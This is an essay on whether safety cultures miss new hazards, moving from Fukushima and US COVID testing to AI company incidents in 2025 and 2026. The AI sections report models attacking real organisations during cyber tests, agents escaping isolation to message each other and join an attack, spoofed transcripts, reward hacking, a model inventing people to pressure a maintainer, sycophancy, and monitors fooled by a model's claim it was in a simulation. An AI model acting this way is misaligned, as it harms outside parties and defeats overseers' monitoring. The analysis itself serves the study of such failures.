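The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The evidence that it had a safety ethos is weaker than the evidence for BP. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, and it then started a programme to improve compliance and safety culture. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* describes its past efforts on nuclear safety, but as a party to the accident, TEPCO had obvious reasons to describe them favourably.

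TEPCO did respond to a hazard it had experienced. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, the company built emergency centres that could withstand severe shaking. The one at Fukushima Daiichi opened in 2010, and staff managed the disaster from there eight months later.

Its managers seem to have shared most firmly the belief that Japanese nuclear plants were already safe. In its 2015 report, the IAEA said a major cause of the accident was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was unthinkable. Operators accepted this assumption, often called the "safety myth" in Japan, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it. The belief was strong in that nearly everyone shared it, but it was the opposite of the questioning attitude that the IAEA considers part of a safety culture.

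In 2002 a government research body said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including near Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that forecast to calculate that the water might reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and the company had planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres.

The engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, in June 2008. In July he decided to ask a professional society of civil engineers to study the method, and to put off building any defences until the society had finished. TEPCO did not give the result to the regulator until 7 March 2011. According to *Lessons from Fukushima*, a Greenpeace report, company officials had dismissed the study as "unrealistic". On 11 March, an earthquake sent a tsunami of roughly 14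 metres over the site. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, the reactors lost their cooling, and three of them melted down.

A sea wall might not have been ready in time even if Muto had approved it. Staff thought one would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars). But TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or put spare batteries and generators on higher ground in much less than the 33 months it had. Asking for more study wasn't unreasonable, but leaving the plant with no extra protection in the meantime was a mistake.

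### Captured regulators and the cost of admitting a flaw

Japan's parliament appointed its own investigators, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), whose chairman called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster". The commission thought the main problem was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the power companies for expertise. The commission found that both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power to the plant, but the agency did not make TEPCO act.

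The agency also failed to pass on a lesson from abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators told nuclear plants to prepare for losing all their normal power and cooling. Japanese officials learned of these measures but did not require power companies to adopt them. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

A second rival explanation is that admitting a flaw would have been expensive. TEPCO's reform team wrote in 2012 that the company had been afraid to add protection against severe accidents. It had told local residents for decades that the plant was safe, so if it built a higher wall, people might conclude that the plant had been unsafe all along, sue the company, and demand that it shut the reactors until the wall was finished. An organisation that had promised only to keep looking for problems would have found it easier to announce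 one.

Commercial pressure matters here, because a closed reactor earns nothing. But the pressure was so strong partly because TEPCO had claimed its plants were perfectly safe, which gave it more to lose by improving them.

Some of the uncertainty about the tsunami estimate was also real. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and TEPCO described its calculation as a trial based on a hypothetical earthquake. Japan's courts have reached different conclusions about what the managers should have foreseen. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, ruling that the forecast had not been reliable enough to make them criminally responsible for failing to shut the plant. Criminal liability requires much more certainty than an engineering decision to install precautions such as watertight doors.

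The Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast, belonged to a different company but had the same regulator. After the local government published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through an unfinished section and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept working, and the reactor cooled down safely.

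Regulatory capture affected both companies, so it can't explain why they behaved differently. But the job at Tokai was much smaller, so its owner may just have had an easier choice. TEPCO's case gives the first view some support, because a shared belief about safety made people reluctant to accept a warning. The phrase "shared safety beliefs" is too broad, though. TEPCO believed it was already safe, and an organisation can be devoted to preventing accidents without believing that.

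### Coronavirus tests in February 2020

In the United States, caution delayed the response to a new threat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical tests, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks infectious diseases and designs tests for them. Neither agency needed to make a profit from testing. Both exist largely to protect people's health, and the CDC had a worldwide reputation for doing so.

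They noticed the virus quickly. Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence in January 2020, and the CDC had designed a test within weeks. The delay came afterwards:

- **4 February:** The government declared an emergency that allowed the FDA to authorise unapproved tests. On the same day, the FDA authorised the CDC's test.
- **About 8 February:** Public health laboratories that had received the CDC's kits began to report that they didn't work. One component often gave a signal in samples that contained no virus.
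- **12 February:** The CDC told the public about the problem.
- **24 February:** The association that represents public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use tests they had developed themselves.
- **26 February:** The agencies allowed laboratories to use the CDC's kit without the faulty component.
- **29 February:** The FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start using their own tests while it reviewed them.

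For about three weeks, most public laboratories had no working test that they were allowed to use. The FDA ordinarily let hospital and university laboratories use tests they had designed for their own patients without its approval. Once the government declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to get authorisation first, so a declaration meant to speed things up made it harder for these laboratories to help.

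In late February, researchers in Seattle who were already collecting swabs for a flu study tested some for the coronavirus without official approval. They soon found an infected teenager who had not travelled abroad, which meant the virus was spreading locally. The CDC's testing criteria had mostly covered people who had been to China or had contact with a known case, so they were badly suited to detecting local spread.

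### Why the rules existed

A bad test can do a lot of harm, particularly when a disease is rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 are infected, and a laboratory tests everyone. The test finds 70% of infections and gives a false positive to 1% of healthy people. The laboratory will find 70 infected people and alarm 999 healthy ones. It will also tell 30 infected people they are fine, and some of them will go to work and infect others.

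The FDA soon had evidence that its concern was justified. In March 2020 it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. More than 100 went on sale, many of them unreliable, and the agency tightened the rules again in May. FDA officials later reported that 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories for tests of current infection, or about two in three, had problems with their design or validation. The agency was judging its own policy, but that rate is too high to dismiss.

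The rules guarded against a bad test much better than against having no test. In the imaginary city, a laboratory that waits for a better test alarms nobody, but it also finds none of the 100 infected people. A regulator is likely to be blamed for an unreliable test that it approved, but less likely to be blamed for infections that nobody finds. The policy of 29 February handled both dangers more sensibly by letting a laboratory begin testing immediately but requiring it to apply for authorisation within 15 working days. The FDA also recommended that the laboratory have its first few positive and negative results checked with an authorised test.

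The main rival explanation is that the rules were harmless and the CDC simply made a faulty test. The health department's lawyers concluded in June 2020 that contamination at a CDC laboratory had probably caused the fault. In 2021, CDC scientists found that one component had been contaminated and another had a design flaw, and in 2023 the department's inspector general blamed weak internal controls. NPR reported that a late check by the CDC had suggested the kits might fail a third of the time, but that it sent them out anyway. The CDC was in too much of a hurry with its own test, but the agency that regulated tests was also too slow to allow others.

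The FDA also said that any company or laboratory could have applied for authorisation in February, and that it had been ready to help them. That is true, but applying took time, and some laboratories lacked the virus samples they needed to show that their tests worked. In a 2022 review, the inspector general found that the FDA had repeatedly changed its emergency policies to make tests more widely available, sometimes knowing that this put their quality at risk. These changes came too late to help in February.

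The official test failed because of the CDC's error, and there was no substitute because of the FDA's rules. South Korea also required authorisation but moved faster. Its officials met test manufacturers in late January and authorised the first commercial test on 4 February, the same day that the FDA authorised the CDC's. By the end of the month South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people. In late February the CDC reported a few hundred people tested, not counting those the US government had brought home from abroad. South Korea had created its fast procedure after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which taught its officials what a shortage of tests could do.

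Of these cases, this one best supports the worry that a safety ethos slows an organisation down. Commercial pressure is a poor explanation, and the people involved were following rules that protected patients in normal times. But the ethos affected how long they kept a rule after it had become more harmful, not whether they saw the virus.

### Hazards and warnings in the four accounts

| | Had the organisation named the hazard? | What happened to the warnings? |
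|---|---|---|
| **Texas City** | Explosions, yes. A review had ruled out overfilling the tower. | Safety staff and workers recognised them. Executives trusted the injury rate. |
| **Deepwater Horizon** | Yes. | The crew explained away a failed test. |
| **Fukushima** | Tsunamis, yes, but not such high ones. | Engineers passed on the estimate. A manager asked for more study. |
| **Coronavirus tests** | New viruses, yes. The rules said little about a shortage of tests. | Laboratories reported the fault within days. The rules changed three weeks later. |

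These organisations all knew of the hazard but missed a larger version of it, or a particular way it could happen. The authorities at Aberfan, by contrast, thought the tips were harmless. The first view predicts that safety-minded organisations will mostly miss hazards outside the threats they have named, and whether these cases fit depends on how broadly those threats are defined. Texas City doesn't fit if the named threat is any explosion, but it does if the threat is defined by specific causes, because overfilling the tower had been ruled out.

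The evidence about warnings is clearer. In three of the four accounts, somebody inside the organisation or working closely with it understood the problem in time to reduce the harm, and the warning reached people who had the power to act but did too little. This is evidence against the idea that shared beliefs mainly stop people from noticing threats. The same thing happened with Challenger, when engineers argued against the launch the night before.

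Shared beliefs did influence what leaders considered a good response. BP's managers answered warnings about explosions with more rules for individual workers. TEPCO prepared for shaking because an earthquake had recently damaged one of its plants. The FDA protected the quality of tests when the urgent problem was that there were too few. All three could believe they were taking safety seriously, and in a narrow sense they were. A safety ethos may therefore do more damage after a warning than before it, because people can turn to a familiar task and feel that they have dealt with the threat.

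These cases support the second view only indirectly. None of the organisations consistently had the habits that Weick and his colleagues recommended, so their failures are weak evidence about organisations that have them. BP does at least show that managers can learn the vocabulary of those habits without changing how they spend money.

### The problem with choosing failures

These cases are well known because they ended badly, so they can't show how often safety-minded organisations fail. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous plants. Half have a strong safety culture, each with a 1% chance of a disaster over ten years, and half have a weak one, each with a 3% chance. On average, the first group will have 5 disasters and the second will have 15. Someone looking for safety-minded organisations that failed would find about five, even though a strong culture reduced the risk by two-thirds.

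Choosing cases because they ended in failure also makes the warnings look more decisive than they were. Perrow's complaint about accident investigations applies here, since many refineries that never exploded may have equally alarming memos in their files. Managers have to decide which warnings to spend money on without knowing which ones will be followed by an accident.

Tokai No. 2 and South Korea's health authorities show that people facing similar threats could act sooner, but they are limited as evidence because anyone looking for a contrast would naturally pick them. The Baker Panel's comparison is less selective because it covered all five of BP's US refineries. The panel found significant weaknesses in process safety at every one, including some complacency about serious risks, and BP relied on injury rates at all of them. The weaknesses that investigators found at Texas City may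 well have made the explosion there more likely, but the other four refineries had many of the same weaknesses and had so far avoided a disaster on that scale.

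## Whether safety-minded AI companies missed new hazards in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic is the best candidate for a strong safety culture among AI companies, yet its safety testing had caused the harm. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had comparable incidents. These cases give some evidence about which hazards safety-minded organisations miss and what happens to the warnings.

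### Four break-ins during safety tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of these exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Models that came across real organisations' systems attacked them as if they were part of the exercise.

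In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. A more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems and stopped after concluding that they were real.

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident from before the other three. The full sequence was:

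- **January 2026:** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target.
- **April:** The earliest of the other three incidents takes place.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** Anthropic starts searching its own records and stops all its cyber evaluations.
- **24 July:** Staff identify three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access.
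- **27 July:** Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the three organisations.
- **30 July:** It publishes its first account.
- **August:** While collecting transcripts for an outside review, staff find the January incident.

The earliest of the first three incidents Anthropic found had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the fourth, from January, for about seven. The two victims the company could reach at first hadn't noticed either. Outsiders prompted both discoveries. Staff found the first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed a failure, and the fourth because they were preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

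Anthropic did respond quickly to OpenAI's disclosure, searching its own records within two days. The first view predicts that, faced with an unfamiliar hazard, its staff would have blamed the attack on OpenAI's carelessness. After finding the fourth incident, they widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that software had picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

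Staff found three break-ins in about a day during the first search, so a shortage of time doesn't explain why nobody had looked since April. This weakens the case for blaming commercial pressure. More likely, few people thought that these tests could hurt anyone. Anthropic wrote that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". The authorities at Aberfan had a similar belief about the tips. However, the first search was easier because staff already knew from OpenAI's incident what to look for, and it missed the January attack.

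### A security drive that left out the tests

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how the company's security team concluded in early April that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Managers moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched from training models to helping with safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their usual work.

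The company admits that this work missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". In the tests that went wrong, it had relied largely on one defence, the set-up of the test environment. If that failed, nothing else would reliably stop the model or alert a person. Staff monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most, software only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards.

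The samples that monitors checked could be very small. In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a periodic document in which it rates the dangers from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of it, reports that one monitor checked 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of the internal traffic that included the cyber incidents.

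A company that only claimed to care about safety would probably not have paused most new product features, so the spring effort is evidence against commercial pressure as a full explanation and fits the first view better. By Anthropic's account, the security team was worried about well-resourced attackers and the growing number of AI agents working inside the company. Those worries were sensible, and they drew attention away from an outside firm's test range.

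### How new was the hazard?

Anthropic says the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but did not involve a new kind of misbehaviour. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had already described milder cases of both in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

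Outsiders had also raised related concerns. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but suspected "other similar behaviors that have not yet been detected". In May it published a report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes. Anthropic had supplied a model and private information for the report, so it had reason to know about the general danger two months before it checked its own tests.

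METR's March review also illustrates how undetected incidents can make people overconfident. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An early version of that model had attacked a real target in January, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew. The attack happened in a test before release, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but it would have been relevant to a review of how the model might misbehave.

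The hazard was still new to Anthropic, judging by what its evaluations measured, even if the hazard's parts were familiar. Its pre-release audits had not shown how serious the two problems were, and the company had never run a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its intended limits.

The list of threats in Anthropic's safety policy may have contributed. According to ai.rud.is, offensive hacking isn't one of the four threat models in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, although it influenced more of the August Risk Report than anything else. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), also finds the omission odd. He accepts the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks the company needs to deal with it in practice.

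He has a broader objection to the part of the Risk Report that describes eight ways misaligned models could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. He thinks these explanations would be evidence about unexpected dangers only if the company hadn't prepared specifically for those eight. People who hold the first view have the same worry about lists of hazards.

### Correcting the first diagnosis

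In its July account, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had set up the tests badly and the models had reasonably mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest at the time, had stopped by itself.

In September it withdrew much of that explanation. Staff had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way in about 1% of cases. When staff replayed parts of the research model's run, it usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

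Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its staff had made a similar mistake to the hypothetical engineer who took a model's notes for a bug. They had found a real fault in the set-up, which Turner might have called a decoy because it seemed to explain everything.

The company publicly corrected itself within six weeks, after several kinds of test, which supports the second view. Reluctance to simplify is useful even when it comes late, but correcting an explanation after harm has occurred is easier than doubting a reassuring one beforehand. Congress and METR were also both asking questions by the time the company made its correction.

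Anthropic has since added tests based on what went wrong. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for two newer models. The company also tried new monitors that review records afterwards. These would have caught the other two incidents it studied in depth but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's written claims that it was in a simulation. So even if Anthropic had used such monitors to check every transcript instead of a small sample, they could have repeated its staff's mistake.

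These improvements fit the last stage of Turner's sequence, in which an organisation adds the latest hazard to its list. It is too early to say whether Anthropic will catch the next unfamiliar one. In October it disclosed that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model had been making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. This happened on 18 July, before the new measures, so it isn't evidence that they failed, but it does show that a model can affect outsiders during work that nobody regards as a cyber exercise.

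### Casar's questions and METR's review

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply had not fully answered most of his questions. He wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He had also asked whether the three known incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth.

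His most useful question was whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic, and who was responsible for checking the logs. The answer would help to decide between the three views. If nobody was assigned to look, the failure was in detection. If someone looked and dismissed the traffic as normal, it was in interpretation. If someone recognised the danger and a manager kept the tests running to meet a release date, that would be strong evidence for the third view. Anthropic has said that neither company knew about the open connection until July, but somebody could still have seen its effects before then.

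An independent investigation could settle the matter. Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR that covers a wide range of transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had broadly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

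METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was about how the company uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published the results of that investigation. Until it does, most of what outsiders know about the four incidents comes from Anthropic.

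### Cheating in training

The clearest example of the second view is Anthropic's handling of its training environments. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, getting a high score by fooling the scoring system instead of doing the task. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a point before the behaviour appeared.

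The team investigated a few odd comments in working code that busy people could easily have ignored, considered what they might mean, and gave up some progress as a result. They were also prepared, because Anthropic had been building tools to detect reward hacking since discovering, late in the training of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the model was prone to it. The February episode therefore shows people recognising an unfamiliar form of a known hazard, which is easier than recognising an entirely new one.

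By spring the same system was in trouble because Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning in some training runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

The third view predicts this. Everyone involved knew that flawed environments were dangerous, but production had outpaced the checks. Anthropic then froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, which the third view doesn't predict. During the freeze, staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. The freeze resembles an error budget, except that Anthropic doesn't mention having agreed a limit in advance.

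Some flawed environments still got through because human reviewers dismissed valid warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, or why. Suppose a reviewer gets 40 warnings a day and 36 are false. After a month she'll expect the next one to be false, and if she has only two minutes to check it, she probably won't notice if it's valid. Her expectation is a narrow belief of the kind Turner described, but her workload helped to create it.

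Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the break-ins. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model was willing to attack outside systems to complete a task, and none of the company's ordinary models misbehaved to the same degree. If rushed production leads to flawed environments, and those lead to reckless models, commercial pressure could have contributed indirectly to the incidents.

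The September assessment makes the link between the hurry in spring and the break-ins less certain. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and such reasoning had not become more common over the training runs it examined. Recklessness could still have come from training, so the link remains plausible but unproven.

### Eleven months without a biological filter

Biological weapons had been on Anthropic's list of threats for years. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that could help someone make such a weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the August Risk Report, the classifiers did not work until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models.

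Around 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models on those platforms during the gap. Outside vendors had hired and vetted these people, and Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got one of the jobs. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody could have noticed the problem by reviewing those records.

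Anthropic later had a model check the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

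The simplest form of the first view doesn't easily explain this case. If an organisation's safety beliefs make it good at handling familiar dangers and bad at handling new ones, it shouldn't leave a safeguard against one of its most feared dangers switched off for eleven months. The third view predicts misses of that kind, but it also predicts that someone recognised the problem and that a manager put schedule or revenue first. Nothing in the published account shows this. The failure looks more like a mistake that was, by its nature, hard to detect.

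A modified version of the first view fits better. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report covered the right danger but not that route to it. The same was true of the break-ins. In both cases, the company watched its customers and outside attackers more carefully than the people and systems working on its behalf. Both gaps also involved outside firms, so each side could assume that the other was checking.

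Anthropic later raised its February rating of the risk of biological and chemical misuse from very low to low. It also raised its current rating for misalignment from very low to low. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the misalignment change to the recent cyber incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it was less certain. This is the sort of caution that people who hold the second view hope for, although in both cases it came after the failure.

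### OpenAI saw a sign in May

OpenAI acknowledged in a report, cited in Casar's letter, that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May 2026. The team's observation was correct, but nobody escalated it as significant. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The agents were communicating extensively by then. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They also found that 7% of the transcripts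 they examined were "spoofed", so the company couldn't have relied on its agents' records even if people had read every page.

Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, each involved a single copy of a model working alone. Anthropic had not detected any of them. OpenAI got further through the four steps of responsiveness because it had seen an early sign of one of its own incidents, but it failed to follow up on that sign.

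Why the observation led to no action is less clear. Someone on the team may have thought the messages were a harmless quirk, a failure of interpretation that would fit the first view. Or they may have been alarmed but too busy to pursue it, which would fit the third view. Robinson's complaint about speed and flexibility supports the second explanation, though he was describing OpenAI in general. The team's own messages from late May might show which is right.

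OpenAI acted more forcefully after the attack. Casar notes that it quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. In late September, according to the Associated Press, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. By then staff warnings could delay a launch, but this came so soon after a public failure that it may not show how the company usually behaves. The caution may fade, as it did at the drug companies that Haunschild and her colleagues studied.

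### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI missed a different hazard in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised and agreed with users far too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the tests it used to decide on a launch had looked good, and none of them specifically measured sycophancy.

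The testers' unease was the kind of signal that Weick and his colleagues would want an organisation to take seriously. Managers gave more weight to measurements of other things, as those at Texas City gave more weight to the injury rate than to workers' fear of explosions. This supports the first view, because managers relied on what they could already measure. The third view can also explain it, since a company in less of a hurry might have waited while someone designed a test.

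By August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's public models for several kinds of misbehaviour. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that sycophancy was among them and appeared regularly in Anthropic's models as well. In its own account of the exercise, OpenAI said that its next model, GPT-5, had improved substantially on sycophancy. Both companies therefore had a similar weakness despite any differences in culture, and OpenAI started to measure it more carefully after it had affected the public.

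### An incident at a safety institute

AISI exists to make advanced AI safer and has no products to sell. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran one cyber challenge 122 times, using several models with their usual safeguards off and deliberately giving them internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the models took unauthorised action against real targets in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

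In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged the possible harm and continued anyway.

Commercial pressure is a poor explanation for AISI's part in this. Its staff may have had deadlines, but no product launch depended on the result. They were running the tests only a few days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had already stopped its own cyber evaluations but didn't publish its findings until 30 July. AISI's staff may have believed, as others had, that a test is a safe place to study danger. The internet connection was deliberate here, so they presumably thought they could manage it.

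AISI reported the incident on 4 August, about a week after the last run. Anthropic had taken about three months to discover its April incident and about seven to discover the January one, but by late July everyone in the field had a reason to look for such incidents. Devotion to safety doesn't always lead to an incident like these. METR (2026) said at the end of August, after an initial scan of its own evaluations, that it had no evidence of any agent hacking outsiders.

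### Which view each fact supports

The table gives the view that each fact fits best and the main reason for doubt. "Narrowed" means shared beliefs narrowed attention, "sharpened" means the right culture sharpened attention, and "pressure" means commercial pressure overrode a thin culture.

| Fact | Best fit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins go unnoticed, one for about seven months | Narrowed | Anthropic had already described milder forms of the behaviour |
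| Anthropic searches its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Sharpened | It took a rival's failure to prompt the search |
| Anthropic blames the set-up, then revises this | Narrowed, then sharpened | Outsiders were already asking questions |
| Staff discard three days of training in February | Sharpened | They already had tools for detecting cheating |
| Training environments outpace vetting | Pressure | The company later froze changes for a month |
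| Reviewers dismiss valid warnings | Narrowed or pressure | Anthropic gives no reasons |
| Biological classifiers stay off for eleven months | Narrowed, in part | Anthropic had long named biological weapons as a threat |
| OpenAI staff see agents communicating in May | Narrowed or pressure | It isn't clear what the team thought it had seen |
| OpenAI releases a sycophantic model | Narrowed or pressure | The company withdrew it within days |
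| AISI's test affects real targets | Narrowed | AISI reported it within about a week |

Safety-minded AI companies missed both named and unnamed hazards in 2025 and 2026. The misses were more alike in where they happened than in the kind of hazard involved. Staff seem to have been slow to suspect places they associated with safety work or with trusted partners, such as test ranges and contractors' platforms. Overlooked places may be a bigger problem at AI companies than overlooked kinds of danger, which are the usual concern of people who worry about narrow attention.

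On the second point, the AI cases differ from the industrial ones. At Texas City and Fukushima, people with the power to act received clear warnings and did too little. Nobody has published evidence of a comparable warning about Anthropic's test ranges, and OpenAI's early sign apparently never reached anyone senior. These seem to be mostly failures of detection and interpretation, which is where failures should occur if the first view is right. That assessment could change if METR or Congress obtained messages from before July.

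### Why these cases can't isolate culture

A few incidents, mostly described by the companies responsible, can't show how much their cultures contributed. A company that searches harder will find more incidents to report. Suppose two companies each had ten serious incidents. One checks everything and finds nine, while the other checks a small sample and finds one. If both publish their findings, the more careful company will look nine times as dangerous. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about gaps in its own safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the August Risk Report made Anthropic look moderately better overall, partly because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to reveal them.

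Companies also choose what to leave out of their reports. Anthropic asked a copy of Claude to review a draft of the Risk Report, and Claude criticised the draft for fully redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how well the models behave. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident secret.

The break-ins also had a cause that affected other companies. All four happened in evaluations by the same outside firm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, and says the site had earlier reported breaches at three labs that involved one vendor. It also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and few people would say that safety dominates Meta's culture. If companies with different cultures have similar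 accidents, the cause could be a supplier or an industry-wide habit. But each company was still responsible for deciding how closely to check the firms it hired.

Differences between models also matter. According to Kumari, when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. A company with an excellent culture could have more incidents in a given month than a careless one because it was testing a more reckless model. Culture may influence how reckless a company's models are, but models trained by the same company behaved very differently.

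The pace of development is a further complication, because an organisation whose products start to change faster could fall behind even if its culture stays the same. METR estimated in its November report that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. To separate the effects of culture and pace, researchers would need to compare several companies that have stronger and weaker safety cultures but work at a similar pace with similar models. Someone outside the companies would also need to search all their records in the same way.

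## Whether caution makes AI companies slow to answer rivals

If a company releases an AI model that writes software far better than anyone else's, and a more cautious rival has nothing to match it six months later, the rival looks slow to outsiders. Its managers may have missed the advance because they were watching for dangers rather than products. They may have noticed it immediately but lacked the computing power to respond. Or they may have had a similar model ready and decided to keep testing it.

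Critics of strong safety cultures mostly worry about managers who fail to notice a rival's advance. A company that notices the advance and chooses to wait can also be rigid, but only if it keeps waiting after its reasons no longer apply.

### Learning from other organisations' accidents

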